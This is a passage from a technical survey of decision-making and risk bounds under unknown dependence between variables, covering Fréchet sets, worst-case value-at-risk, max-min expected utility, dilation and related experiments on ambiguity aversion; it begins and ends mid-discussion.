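In this model the decision-maker commits to a rule before seeing any signals, and the worst case is the correlation under which the rule as a whole performs worst. In a 2020 paper on combining forecasts, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin instead consider a decision-maker who already has the forecasts and asks what they could mean under different correlations.

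The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose a doctor has two tests that are each right 80 per cent of the time, whichever disease the patient has, and the Covid drug has the same payoffs as before. Following one test guarantees an expected payoff of ½(0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20) = 10. If that test is positive and the other is negative, this combination could have any probability from 0 to 0.2 under either disease. A doctor who considers the worst case only after seeing the results must therefore allow for the possibility that this combination occurs only in flu patients. This doctor treats only when both tests are positive, which guarantees an expected payoff of ½(0.6 × 30 − 0.2 × 20) = 7.

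Levy and Razin avoid such extreme conclusions by limiting how strong the correlation can be. Suppose correlation can change the probability of any combination of test results by at most 10 per cent from its value under independence. When the tests disagree, Covid is then at least 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 times as likely as flu. Treatment is worthwhile when that ratio is above 0.67, so the doctor treats. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that committing to a rule in advance suits guidelines for a whole population, and that judging the signals after they arrive may suit a decision about one patient.

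### Does ignoring sources waste evidence?

Using only one source can discard a lot of evidence. If 101 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is almost certain to be right.

But the majority can do much worse if the errors are correlated. On average 30.3 advisers are wrong, and the majority is wrong whenever at least 51 are, so it could be wrong with probability 30.3/51, or 59 per cent. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* that when there are many equally reliable advisers, it is optimal to follow one at random, that is, to choose each action with a probability equal to the share of advisers who recommend it. This holds whether the aim is to maximise the worst-case payoff, minimise regret or secure the largest possible fraction of the best achievable payoff.

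The single-source rule is optimal only relative to a set that includes every possible correlation. Someone who has good reason to think that the advisers work independently should use a smaller set, and then no longer has a reason to ignore most of them. But de Oliveira and colleagues show that knowing that all the correlation comes from a common origin, such as a shared dataset, does not make the set smaller, because an unknown common origin can produce any joint distribution of the signals.

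Knowing the joint distribution of some of the sources helps. A doctor who knows how X-ray and MRI results are correlated, but not how either relates to a new genetic test, can treat the two scans as one source and apply the same theorems. This doesn't work if the known groups overlap, for example if the doctor knows how the MRI relates to the X-ray and to the genetic test, but not how the X-ray and the genetic test relate to each other.

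## Adding information about dependence and allowing for estimated marginals

Bounds from marginals alone can be too wide to guide a decision. For the eight Pareto losses in the section on sums, the 99 per cent value-at-risk of the total could be anywhere from 9 to 141.7, so a bank would learn little about how much capital to hold. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016) make this criticism in *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances*, and add that assuming complete ignorance about dependence is often unrealistic, because analysts can estimate correlations, or the joint distribution function at some points, with reasonable accuracy.

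Any extra fact removes joint distributions from the Fréchet set, so the worst case either improves or stays the same. A limit on the expectation of some function h(X₁, …, Xₙ) adds one linear constraint to the transport problem. In the dual, we can then add a multiple of h to the dual functions, just as a trader can add a contract on several assets to a hedge. The worst case improves only if the new constraint excludes every joint distribution that attains or approaches it.

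### Known distributions of overlapping groups

Sometimes we know the joint distribution of each of several groups of variables. If the groups don't overlap, we can treat each one as a single variable. The distributions of overlapping groups can be incompatible. For example, we can't require every pair among three fair coins to land differently, because at least two of the coins must match.

Checking for such contradictions is NP-complete. To see why, take a network and let each point have one of three colours at random. For every link, require that its two ends be equally likely to have any of the six ordered pairs of different colours. Any outcome of a joint distribution that meets these requirements colours the network so that no linked points match. Conversely, if such a colouring exists, permuting its three colours at random gives a joint distribution that meets the requirements. So a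 fast test for contradictions would also decide whether a network has a three-colouring, which is a standard NP-complete problem. (The test is no harder than that, because a valid joint distribution, if there is one, needs only about as many outcomes as there are constraints.)

The difficulty disappears if the groups have the running intersection property, which means we can list them so that the variables each group shares with earlier groups all lie in one of those earlier groups. The pairs (X₁, X₂), (X₂, X₃) and (X₃, X₄) have this property. If they agree on the distributions of X₂ and X₃, we can draw X₁ and X₂ together, then X₃ given X₂, then X₄ given X₃. Adding the pair (X₁, X₄) would create a loop, and the pairs would no longer have the property.

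The worst case is also easy to compute when two groups share one variable. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2025) describes a method due to Rüschendorf that solves an ordinary transport problem for each value of the shared variable and then averages the results. Suppose the factory knows how each supplier's punctuality depends on the motorway, which is clear on 80 per cent of days.

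| | Clear | Blocked | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B on time | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest probability that both are on time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Highest probability that both are on time | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The factory's worst-case expected earnings rise from 30 to 40, because the old worst case had the suppliers late on different days more often than the motorway allows. The best case is still 60. Treatment-effect bounds narrow in the same way when we adjust for patients' characteristics.

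### A limit on the variance of the sum

Lux and Papapantoleon credit Bernard, Rüschendorf and Vanduffel with bounds that apply when an upper limit on the variance of the total loss is known. Because the marginals fix the mean of the total, this limit is one linear constraint on the expected square of the total.

Suppose the total has mean m and standard deviation at most s, and reaches v with probability α. Its average over that event is at least v, so its average over the other outcomes must be correspondingly low. The variance is then at least (v − m)² × α/(1 − α), which gives

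v ≤ m + s√((1 − α)/α).

For a probability of 10 per cent, the total can therefore be at most three standard deviations above its mean.

For small portfolios this may not help at all. The section on sums considered three losses, each uniform between 0 and 100, whose total had a worst-case value-at-risk of 285 at the 90 per cent level. One worst-case dependence makes the total 285 with probability 0.1 and 135 otherwise. The total then has a standard deviation of 45, compared with 50 under independence. So even if we learn that the standard deviation is no higher than under independence, the worst-case value-at-risk is still 285.

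With 100 such losses, the limit is much more useful. The mean of the total is 5,000, and the worst-case value-at-risk from marginals alone is 9,500. Under the worst dependence, the total has a standard deviation of at least 1,500, compared with about 289 under independence. If we know the standard deviation is at most 500, the bound falls to 6,500.

### One variable never exceeds another

In some applications we know that X ≤ Y in every outcome. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) gives the example of flood damage, which reaches the upper floors of a building only after severe damage to the lower ones. In the transport problem, we can impose this constraint by assigning infinite cost to every pair (x, y) with x > y.

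The order constraint X ≤ Y usually rules out the countermonotonic copula. The directional lower coupling takes its place. This coupling sets X = Y on the part that the two marginals share and moves the remaining probability of X upwards to the remaining probability of Y. Among all couplings that satisfy the constraint, it gives the lowest expectation of every supermodular function. For value-at-risk, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst case applies this coupling to the upper tails of the two losses.

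Let X exceed x with probability 1/x for x ≥ 1, and let Y exceed y with probability 2/y for y ≥ 2. Their 99 per cent values-at-risk are 100 and 200.

| Assumption | Worst 99 per cent value-at-risk of X + Y |
|---|---|
| Comonotonic | 300 |
| X ≤ Y in every outcome | 400 |
| Marginals only | 583 |

The order constraint rules out the unconstrained worst case, which pairs very large values of X with moderate values of Y. But Chen and colleagues warn that the constraint helps most when the two losses are similar in size, and that this is also when it is hardest to justify.

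In a clinical trial, the same constraint means that the treatment never lowers anyone's response. Côté and Wang call this monotone treatment response and give an algorithm for the highest possible probability that the effect exceeds k. The algorithm starts with two equally long lists of responses, one with the treatment and one without.

1. Take the untreated responses in order, from highest to lowest.
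2. Match each with the smallest unused treated response that exceeds it by more than k.
3. If there is none, match it with the smallest unused treated response that is at least as high.

In one of their examples, the untreated responses are 0, 0.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the treated ones are 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and k is 2. The algorithm matches untreated 5 with treated 5, 4 with 7, 3 with 6, 2 with 3, 0.5 with 3.5 and 0 with 4. Four of the six effects exceed 2, so the highest probability is 2/3. Without the order constraint it would be 5/6, because we could match untreated 5 with treated 4 and give everyone else an effect above 2. The lowest probability is 1/3 with or without the constraint.

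Sometimes the constraint leaves only one possible joint distribution. If two people's untreated responses are 0 and 5 and their treated responses are 3 and 8, both must gain 3. The marginals alone would also allow one person to gain 8 and the other to lose 2.

Data on a partial treatment can also help if responses never fall as the treatment gets stronger. Suppose two people's responses are 0 and 2 without treatment, 1 and 3 with half the dose, and 2 and 4 with the full dose. Without the half-dose data, one person might go from 0 to 4 while the other stays at 2. With those data, the person who starts at 2 must go to 3 and then to 4, so both people gain 2. The half-dose marginal is informative only because the assumption links it to the other two.

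The marginals can refute the order constraint but cannot confirm it. If some percentile of the treated responses is lower than the same percentile of the untreated ones, the treatment must have lowered someone's response. If no percentile is lower, the comonotonic coupling satisfies the constraint, but other couplings may violate it.

### Staying close to a reference copula

An analyst may have a rough model of the dependence and want protection against moderate errors in it. The ambiguity set then contains only joint distributions that have the given marginals and lie within a chosen distance of the model. Gao and Kleywegt use the copula of the data as the model when joint data exist, and independence when they don't.

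They reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of distance, because it is infinite whenever a distribution puts probability where the reference has none. If the reference consists of 30 joint observations, any distribution at a finite distance from it can put probability only on those 30 points. With continuous data, no two points share a coordinate, so the marginals fix the probability of every point and the ambiguity set contains only the reference. Grouping the data into bins avoids this, but there is no general rule for choosing the bins.

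Gao and Kleywegt therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It allows probability to move to new points and gives more sensible comparisons when dependence is strong. Two normal variables with correlation 0.99 behave much like two with correlation 0.9999, and less like two with correlation 0.5. The Wasserstein distance between the 0.99 and 0.9999 copulas is 0.03, compared with 0.15 between the 0.99 and 0.5 copulas. The corresponding Kullback–Leibler divergences are 47.2 and 22.6, which rank the 0.5 copula as closer.

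To find the highest expected loss, let ℓ be the loss, P₀ the reference, r the allowed distance and c(x, y) the cost of moving a unit of probability from x to y. The dual, in the form given by Eckstein, Kupper and Pohl (2020), in *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks*, is to minimise

λr + E[φ₁(X₁)] + … + E[φₙ(Xₙ)] + E_P₀[ sup over y of { ℓ(y) − φ₁(y₁) − … − φₙ(yₙ) − λc(X, y) } ]

over λ ≥ 0 and the dual functions. The new variable λ is a price for moving away from the reference. If λ is zero, this reduces to the dual for marginals alone. A higher λ lowers the last term, because it penalises moves away from the reference, but it also raises λr. Eckstein and colleagues approximate the dual functions with neural networks, and their version of the duality theorem also covers known joint distributions of separate groups.

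In the factory example, the reference is independence, and the distance between two outcomes is the number of suppliers whose status differs. Lowering the probability that both are on time by δ means moving probability δ from "both" to "only A" and δ from "neither" to "only B", for a total distance of 2δ. With an allowed distance of 0.1, worst-case expected earnings are 37, between the 42 under independence and the 30 from marginals alone. A limit of 0.24 or more has no effect.

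### Hidden dependence

Information about the bulk of a joint distribution may constrain its extremes very little. Suppose we learn that two losses are both below their medians with probability 0.4. Each loss falls between its 40th and 50th percentiles with probability 0.1, so both are below their 40th percentiles with probability at least 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, whereas the marginals alone would allow zero. But the probability that both exceed their 99th percentiles can still be anything from 0 to 0.01, the same range that the marginals alone allow.

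In *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) ask when information about dependence fails to improve the worst case. They say that losses have hidden dependence if every loss takes its highest values in an event of small probability 1 − γ and a reference copula describes the dependence in all other outcomes. Within that event, the losses may depend on one another in any way.

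For any risk measure that depends only on the worst 1 − γ of outcomes, a search over dependences of this form gives the same worst case as a search over all copulas. To prove this, we start from any dependence and take the outcomes with the highest total loss, which together have probability 1 − γ. We move every loss in these outcomes into the top 1 − γ of its own distribution, keeping the order of its values. This lowers none of the losses, so the total doesn't fall in any of these outcomes. We then arrange the remaining values according to the reference copula.

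When 1 − γ is small, the new joint distribution is close to the reference. De Vecchi and colleagues conclude that, however small the allowed distance, there is a level γ beyond which the distance limit does not lower the worst case. The same holds if we limit how far correlations can differ from those of the reference. For example, if the reference is independence and the correlation between the percentiles of any two losses can be at most 0.03 in absolute value, then by their formula the worst-case value-at-risk at the 99 per cent level is exactly as high as with no information about dependence.

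They apply the result to 500 equal loans that each default with probability 1 per cent. The reference model, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1 between the borrowers' liabilities, gives a 99.9 per cent value-at-risk of 41 defaults. They choose the allowed distance by measuring how far this model is from one with a Student's t copula with 20 degrees of freedom, which is hard to tell apart from a Gaussian copula in real data. Within that distance, all 500 loans can default together with a probability of about 0.15 per cent, so the worst-case value-at-risk is 500, the same as from the marginals alone. Expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level can be at least 3.6 times its value under the reference model.

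Such a collapse may seem implausible, and reliable knowledge of joint defaults would rule it out, because any two loans would default together with a probability of at least 0.15 per cent, about eight times as often as under the reference. But if a collapse has a probability of 0.15 per cent a year, there is about a 93 per cent chance that fifty years of records contain none. De Vecchi and colleagues argue that a wide range of possible tail behaviour should stay open when there is not enough data on the tail.

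A better remedy is information about the extremes themselves. Lux and Papapantoleon assume that we know the distribution of the largest loss in some groups. For two losses, this determines how often both exceed any level, because

P(both exceed t) = P(X₁ > t) + P(X₂ > t) − P(the larger exceeds t).

In their examples, bounds that use such information become tighter as the confidence level rises. They contrast this with related results in the literature.

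### Estimated marginals

Everything so far has assumed exact marginals. Fan, Park and Xu instead allow each marginal to be any distribution within a chosen transport distance of an estimate. For two variables with estimated marginals F₁ and F₂, the adversary chooses a joint distribution whose marginals G₁ and G₂ satisfy

K₁(F₁, G₁) ≤ δ₁ and K₂(F₂, G₂) ≤ δ₂,

where K₁ and K₂ are transport costs. If both radii are zero, this is the ordinary Fréchet set. Fan and colleagues prove strong duality and show that the worst case changes continuously with the radii, so a small error in the marginals cannot cause a sudden jump in it. They also extend the Makarov bounds on a sum to this setting.

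In the factory example, if the distance between "on time" and "late" is 1, a radius of 0.05 allows each supplier's on-time probability to differ from its estimate by up to 0.05. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are on time can then be as low as 0.65 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.20 and as high as 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65.

An error of 0.05 is about two standard errors when the factory has 400 days of records for each supplier. The next table shows how the range changes with more data.

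| Separate records for each supplier | Allowed error in each probability | Range for both on time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 days | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| 40,000 days | 0.005 | 0.29 to 0.605 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 to 0.60 |

More separate records of each supplier would reduce the statistical error in the marginals, but the range would never become narrower than 0.30 to 0.60, because such records cannot reduce the ambiguity about dependence. If the factory instead recorded both suppliers on the same 400 days, it could directly estimate the probability that both are on time, to within about 0.05.

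The radii can also account for differences between the population that supplied the data and the one the decision will affect. Fan and colleagues apply their method to choosing treatments for a new population. More data from the original population would not justify a smaller radius in that case.

### Probability boxes and a decision model

Some inputs have no sample, only a plausible range and perhaps an average. A probability box describes such an input by lower and upper bounds on its distribution function. For example, if a quantity lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032 and has median 0.0016, its distribution function is between 0 and ½ below the median and between ½ and 1 above it. The ambiguity set then contains every joint distribution whose marginals fit inside their boxes.

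*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) computes bounds for such sets by dividing each input's probability scale into slices. Each slice corresponds to an interval of possible values, and a cell combines one slice from each input. The method finds the lowest and highest model output in each cell, then uses a linear program to distribute probability over the cells, with the total for each slice fixed. This is the transport problem again, with intervals in place of exact values, and it grows just as quickly. Twenty inputs with five slices each would give about 95 trillion cells.

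In Iskandar's example, an inspector tests some animals from an imported herd and destroys the herd if a test detects disease. Diseased animals that pass cause an outbreak. The infection probability has the box described above, and the cost of an outbreak has a box with a range of 5 to 20 million and a mean of 10 million. The test's sensitivity (its rate of correct results for diseased animals) and specificity (its rate of correct results for healthy animals) have exact distributions with means of 0.85 and 0.90.

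Iskandar calculates the range for the median of the expected loss, and for the probability that this loss exceeds 3 million, in eleven scenarios. The table shows five of them. "Inputs" means the infection probability and the outbreak cost, and "test" means sensitivity and specificity.

| Inputs | Test | Between inputs and test | Median loss (millions) | Probability of exceeding 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
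| Independent | Independent | Independent | 0.308 to 2.912 | 0 to 0.477 |
| Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula | Independent | 0.308 to 2.884 | 0 to 0.463 |
| Unknown | Gaussian copula | Independent | 0.308 to 3.024 | 0 to 0.500 |
| Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 0.308 to 2.968 | 0 to 0.500 |
| Independent | Gaussian copula | Unknown | 0.308 to 3.080 | 0 to 0.525 |

Iskandar concludes that assumptions about dependence materially affect the results. These assumptions raise the upper limits, but the imprecise marginals have a much larger effect in this model. The range for the median is 2.6 million wide under independence, and the widest scenario adds only about 6 per cent. A conventional analysis with exact distributions and independent inputs gives a single median of 1.434 million. Better evidence about the infection probability and the outbreak cost would probably narrow the range more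 than better evidence about dependence.

The upper limit for the median falls from 3.024 million to 2.968 million when the dependence between sensitivity and specificity changes from a Gaussian copula to unknown. An exact calculation could not produce this drop, because the set of all copulas includes the Gaussian one, so differences of about 0.05 million may be numerical error. No scenario leaves all the dependence unknown at once, so the full range could be wider than any in the table.

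## Whether it is rational to decide by the worst dependence

The two fair coins from the section on choosing an action match with an unknown probability m. Two heads and two tails each have probability m/2, and each mixed result has probability (1 − m)/2. The Fréchet ambiguity set contains one such distribution for every m from 0 to 1. Someone who decides by the worst case would pay nothing for a bet that pays 1 if the coins match, and nothing for a bet that pays 1 if they differ, although one of the two bets is sure to win. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this caution is rational.

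### The axioms for max-min expected utility

Economists call this way of deciding max-min expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave its best-known defence, which appeared in a journal in 1989. They consider a person who ranks acts. An act yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state of the world, and a mixture of two acts uses a random device to choose between them. The ranking must meet five conditions:

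- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so no act is infinitely better or worse than another.
- If one act is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the person prefers. (This is certainty-independence. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state.)
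- If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. (This is uncertainty aversion.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }.

The set C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

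Ordinary expected utility requires a stronger independence condition, which covers mixtures with any act. Suppose a person considers the bet that the coins match and the bet that they differ equally good. Under full independence, the bets remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with the bet on a match, so the bet on a match must be as good as a half-and-half mixture of the two bets. But the mixture wins with probability ½ whatever m is, while the bet on a match might never win, so many people would prefer the mixture. Certainty-independence allows this preference because it covers only mixtures with constant acts, which cannot offset the uncertainty in another act.

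The axioms leave the choice of C open. A person who treats the coins as independent satisfies every axiom, with C containing only m = ½, and so does someone who considers every m between 0.4 and 0.6. In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct C from the person's preferences. For each act, they find a distribution that gives this act the value the person assigns to it and gives no other act less than its assigned value. They then combine these distributions into a convex set.

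We can infer from certain choices that the person's set C is the full Fréchet set. If the person values a bet on either side of either coin at ½, every distribution in C must make both coins fair. If the person also values the bet on a match and the bet on a difference at 0, C must contain both m = 0 and m = 1 and, because it is convex, everything in between. So deciding by the worst dependence is consistent with the axioms, but they give no reason to use such a large set.

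Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest that C can be read as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. The theorem then supports the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems without a known prior distribution. On this reading, the Fréchet set is the natural choice for someone who knows only the marginals. Someone who also knows that the quantities are independent may use a much smaller set. When two sources of uncertainty are independent, Gilboa and Schmeidler combine their sets by taking all products of one distribution from each, and mixtures of these products. If both marginals are exact, this leaves only the independent joint distribution. The Fréchet set is therefore justified only if there is no good reason to think that the quantities are unrelated.

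### Do people dislike unknown correlation?

Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, tested whether people care about unknown dependence. They showed participants two urns, each with two balls that could be red or black, and told them nothing else about the contents. One ball would be drawn from each urn. Participants could bet on the colour of the ball drawn from one urn, or on whether the two drawn balls were the same colour or different colours.

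Suppose someone prefers a bet on red from one urn to a bet on "same", and a bet on black from that urn to a bet on "different". No probability distribution can explain both choices, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, as do those of "same" and "different". Red therefore cannot be more likely than "same" while black is more likely than "different". A dislike of not knowing how the urns are related explains both choices, because that relation affects bets on "same" and "different" but not bets on one urn.

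To identify strict preferences, Epstein and Halevy offered prizes of $25 on one bet and $26 on the other. A participant who still chose the $25 bet strictly preferred it. A separate group compared each bet with a list of sure amounts. The table shows how many participants fell into each category.

| | Choices between bets | Lists of sure amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefer betting on one urn | 25 | 25 |
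| Strictly prefer betting on both urns | 10 | 18 |
| Weakly prefer betting on one urn | 30 | 5 |
| Weakly prefer betting on both urns | 15 | 1 |
| No strict preference, and in neither weak group | 15 | 17 |
| Think one of "same" and "different" more likely | 34 | 8 |
| Total | 129 | 74 |

In the first group 19 per cent strictly avoided bets on the relation between the urns, and in the second 34 per cent did. By comparison, 47 and 41 per cent strictly preferred an urn with one red and one black ball to an urn with unknown contents, the aversion that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The large differences between the columns suggest that the method of measurement affects the results.

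The experiment does not exactly match a Fréchet set, because the contents of each urn were also unknown. Someone who disliked unknown contents and unknown dependence equally would show no strict preference here, but might still avoid a bet on the relation between two fair coins. In the first group, 20 of the 63 participants with a strict attitude to Ellsberg's urns showed no strict preference between one urn and two. The figures may therefore understate how many people would avoid unknown dependence when they know the marginals.

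Epstein and Halevy also show that a simpler explanation, uncertainty about a composition shared by both urns, cannot explain some participants' choices. Suppose a participant thinks that both urns have the same unknown share p of red balls and that the draws are otherwise independent. The balls then have the same colour with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below ½, so a bet on "same" is at least as good as a bet on an urn with known, equal numbers of each colour. Anyone who dislikes a single unknown urn should then prefer "same" to a bet on that urn. Yet 12 of the 60 participants in the first group who strictly disliked the unknown urn strictly preferred betting on one urn to betting on two, as did 9 of the 30 in the second.

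These results show that some people will give up money to avoid unknown dependence. They do not settle whether those people choose wisely.

### Choquet integration over copulas

Schmeidler had earlier proposed another model, Choquet expected utility. It replaces the set of distributions with a capacity ν, which assigns a number to each event and never assigns a smaller number to a larger event, but need not be additive. For a nonnegative payoff ψ, the Choquet integral is

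∫ ν(ψ > z) dz, taken over all z ≥ 0.

When ν(A) is the lowest probability of A over all copulas, this rule values each layer of the payoff under the dependence that is worst for that layer. For a contract that pays 1 for each head in two fair coin tosses, it adds the lowest probability of at least one head, ½, to the lowest probability of two heads, 0. It therefore values the contract at ½, although the expected payment is 1 under every dependence. The bonuses for punctual suppliers in the section on events raised the same problem.

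Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the two models agree if ν is supermodular and C contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability ν assigns it. The Fréchet set meets the second condition, since any distribution that respects the lowest probabilities of events about one variable must have the right marginals. But the lowest probabilities over all copulas are not supermodular, because the highest probabilities are not submodular.

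The two models can still give the same value for some payoffs. Côté and Wang study this for losses, where the Choquet integral uses the highest possible probability of each event and is never below the worst-case expected loss. They prove that the two are equal for a bounded and upper semicontinuous loss ψ if and only if a single copula maximises the probability that ψ > z for every z. This is because some copula C\* attains the worst-case expected loss, which is the integral of C\*(ψ > z) over z. The Choquet integral is the integral of the highest possible probabilities of ψ > z, so the two can be equal only if C\* attains those probabilities too.

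The maximum of several uniform variables passes this test, because the coupling in which exactly one variable exceeds a common level maximises the probability that the maximum exceeds any given threshold. The sum of two uniform variables fails it, because the sum's expectation is 1 under every copula but its upper Choquet value is 1.5.

Côté and Wang also give a formula for payoffs of two variables whose sets {ψ > z} are convex. The upper probability of each set is then the length of its shorter projection, so the Choquet integral adds up these lengths. Their example is

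ψ(u₁, u₂) = 1 − (u₁ − ½)²/0.36 − (u₂ − ½)²/0.25,

for which the formula gives 2/3. But this payoff is additive, and its expectation is about 0.435 under every copula. Someone who knows the marginals thus has a strong reason to prefer max-min expected utility to the Choquet rule, which misvalues payoffs whose expectation the marginals determine.

### Dilation and dynamic inconsistency

Max-min expected utility has its own problem when information arrives in stages. Suppose we see the first coin before deciding whether to bet on the second. By Bayes' rule, the second coin lands heads with probability (m/2)/(1/2) = m if the first landed heads, and 1 − m if it landed tails.

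| | Before the first toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the second coin lands heads | ½ | m | 1 − m |
| Range over all dependences | exactly ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Worst-case value of a bet on heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Either result widens the probability from exactly ½ to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect in 1993 and called it dilation.

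A max-min agent would pay 0.45 for the bet before the first toss, for a sure expected gain of 0.05. After the toss, the agent would refuse to pay any positive price, whichever way the coin landed. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the agent knows in advance that the later choice will go against the present preference. An agent who had already bought the bet for 0.45 would sell it for 0.01 after either outcome, losing 0.44 for certain.

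The agent should also pay to avoid free information. Suppose the bet goes on sale at 0.45 only after the first toss. The agent will refuse it after seeing the result but buy it otherwise, so not looking is worth up to 0.05 to the agent.

The calculation updates every distribution in the set separately. Another common method, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability. The two methods give the same result here, because the first coin lands heads with probability ½ under every distribution in the set.

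### Is dilation a mistake?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows a flaw in representing belief by a set of probabilities. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim q is true. A friend who knows covers the heads and tails markings on a fair coin, then writes the true claim, "q" or "not q", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The coin lands with "q" facing up. You now know that it landed heads if and only if q is true.

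Let p be the probability of q. The coin shows "q" if q is true and it lands heads, or if q is false and it lands tails, so the probability that it shows "q" is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Given that it shows "q", the probability that it landed heads is ½p/½ = p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, so can this probability of heads. White finds this absurd, because seeing the label seems to give you no evidence about how a fair coin landed. If the probability of heads stays at ½, the probability of q must also be ½, and it should have been ½ from the start.

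The same construction works for any event whose probability is not exact, as long as there is a fair coin independent of that event. This explains why, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, anyone who accepts that fair coins exist can avoid dilation only by giving up upper and lower probabilities that differ. We therefore cannot remove dilation by excluding a few odd examples.

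White's case also seems to violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that your present beliefs should match the beliefs you expect to hold later. If you know you will have the interval from 0 to 1 whichever side faces up, it seems you should have it already. James Joyce replied that the two later states of belief are different even though they cover the same interval. With the two coins, the probability of heads on the second is m after one result and 1 − m after the other, so any distribution that raises it in one case lowers it in the other, and the average is always ½. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account combined with Reflection still leads to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of the account must then find a compelling reason to reject Reflection, or accept that the rational probabilities in White's case are exact.

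Hart and Titelbaum's *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015) answers White differently. White's story involves learning that two claims are either both true or both false, and Hart and Titelbaum argue that learning this kind of fact is bound to have counterintuitive results anyway.

Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler point out that dilation requires evidence that leaves open some interaction between the events. If we know that the coins are independent, then m = ½ and seeing the first coin doesn't change the probability of heads on the second. If we don't know this, the first coin might reveal the second completely, and we can't tell whether heads on the first makes heads on the second more or less likely. Assigning a probability of exactly ½ after seeing the first coin would then express confidence that we lack.

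Their reply seems convincing for the coins, because the example assumes that the dependence is unknown. It supports the change in belief but does not remove the incentive to pay for ignorance, which comes from combining that belief with a decision rule based only on the worst case.

### An experiment on dilation

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. Participants could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. They then received a message stating the ball's colour, but whether it was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition.

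This closely matches the two-coin example. Each colour has probability ½ of being drawn from the urn and ½ of being named in the message, but nobody knows how likely the two are to match. Suppose the message could be true with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability that the ball has a given colour is ½ before the message, but could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 after it. An ambiguity-averse person who updates in the standard way should therefore value the bet less after either message, and should pay not to receive one.

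Participants who were averse or neutral to ambiguity typically did neither, and most did not change their valuation at all. If dilation were at work, more strongly averse participants should have changed their valuations more, but they did not reliably do so. Participants who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that averse participants may use a different updating rule or may choose to ignore the message. Ignoring a message can prevent a loss for a max-min agent, though it has no benefit for someone who maximises ordinary expected utility.

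### Restoring consistency

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a max-min agent stays consistent if the set of distributions is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining the first-stage distribution of one member with conditional distributions taken from any members, one for each first-stage result.

The Fréchet set for the coins is not rectangular. Let a be the probability that the second coin lands heads after the first lands heads, and b the probability that it lands heads after the first lands tails. In the Fréchet set, a = m and b = 1 − m, so a + b = 1. To make the set rectangular, we have to allow every pair (a, b) with both between 0 and 1. The probability that the second coin lands heads is then (a + b)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

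The agent now values the bet at 0 both before and after the first toss, so the inconsistency disappears. But the new set includes a = b = 0, under which the second coin never lands heads, so the agent has given up the knowledge that the second coin is fair.

A smaller rectangular set cannot avoid this problem. If every member makes both coins fair, a + b must equal 1 for every combination of allowed a and b, which is possible only if each has a single value. So a rectangular set that keeps both marginals contains only one joint distribution and leaves no uncertainty about dependence.

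The agent can instead choose a plan in advance and keep to it. Shishkin and Ortoleva describe a rule of this kind, by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, and consider it compatible with their results. The plan to buy the bet at 0.45 whatever the first coin shows has an expected gain of

½(m − 0.45) + ½(1 − m − 0.45) = 0.05

for every m. After heads, however, the agent buys a bet that may be worthless, on the grounds that it would have been valuable after tails. Critics object that a result which can no longer happen should not affect the choice. As with medical guidelines, the plan is easier to defend as a policy for many cases with the same m, because the gains and losses then offset one another.

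### Rival decision rules

Other rules use the same information but don't consider only the worst dependence. The table shows the most that a follower of each rule would pay for each of three bets on the coins, and for the earnings of the factory that receives 100 when both suppliers are on time. The probability that both are on time is between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Rule | Second coin lands heads | Coins match | Second coin lands heads, after seeing the first | Factory's earnings |
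|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min over the Fréchet set | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Uniform prior over the possible probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45 |
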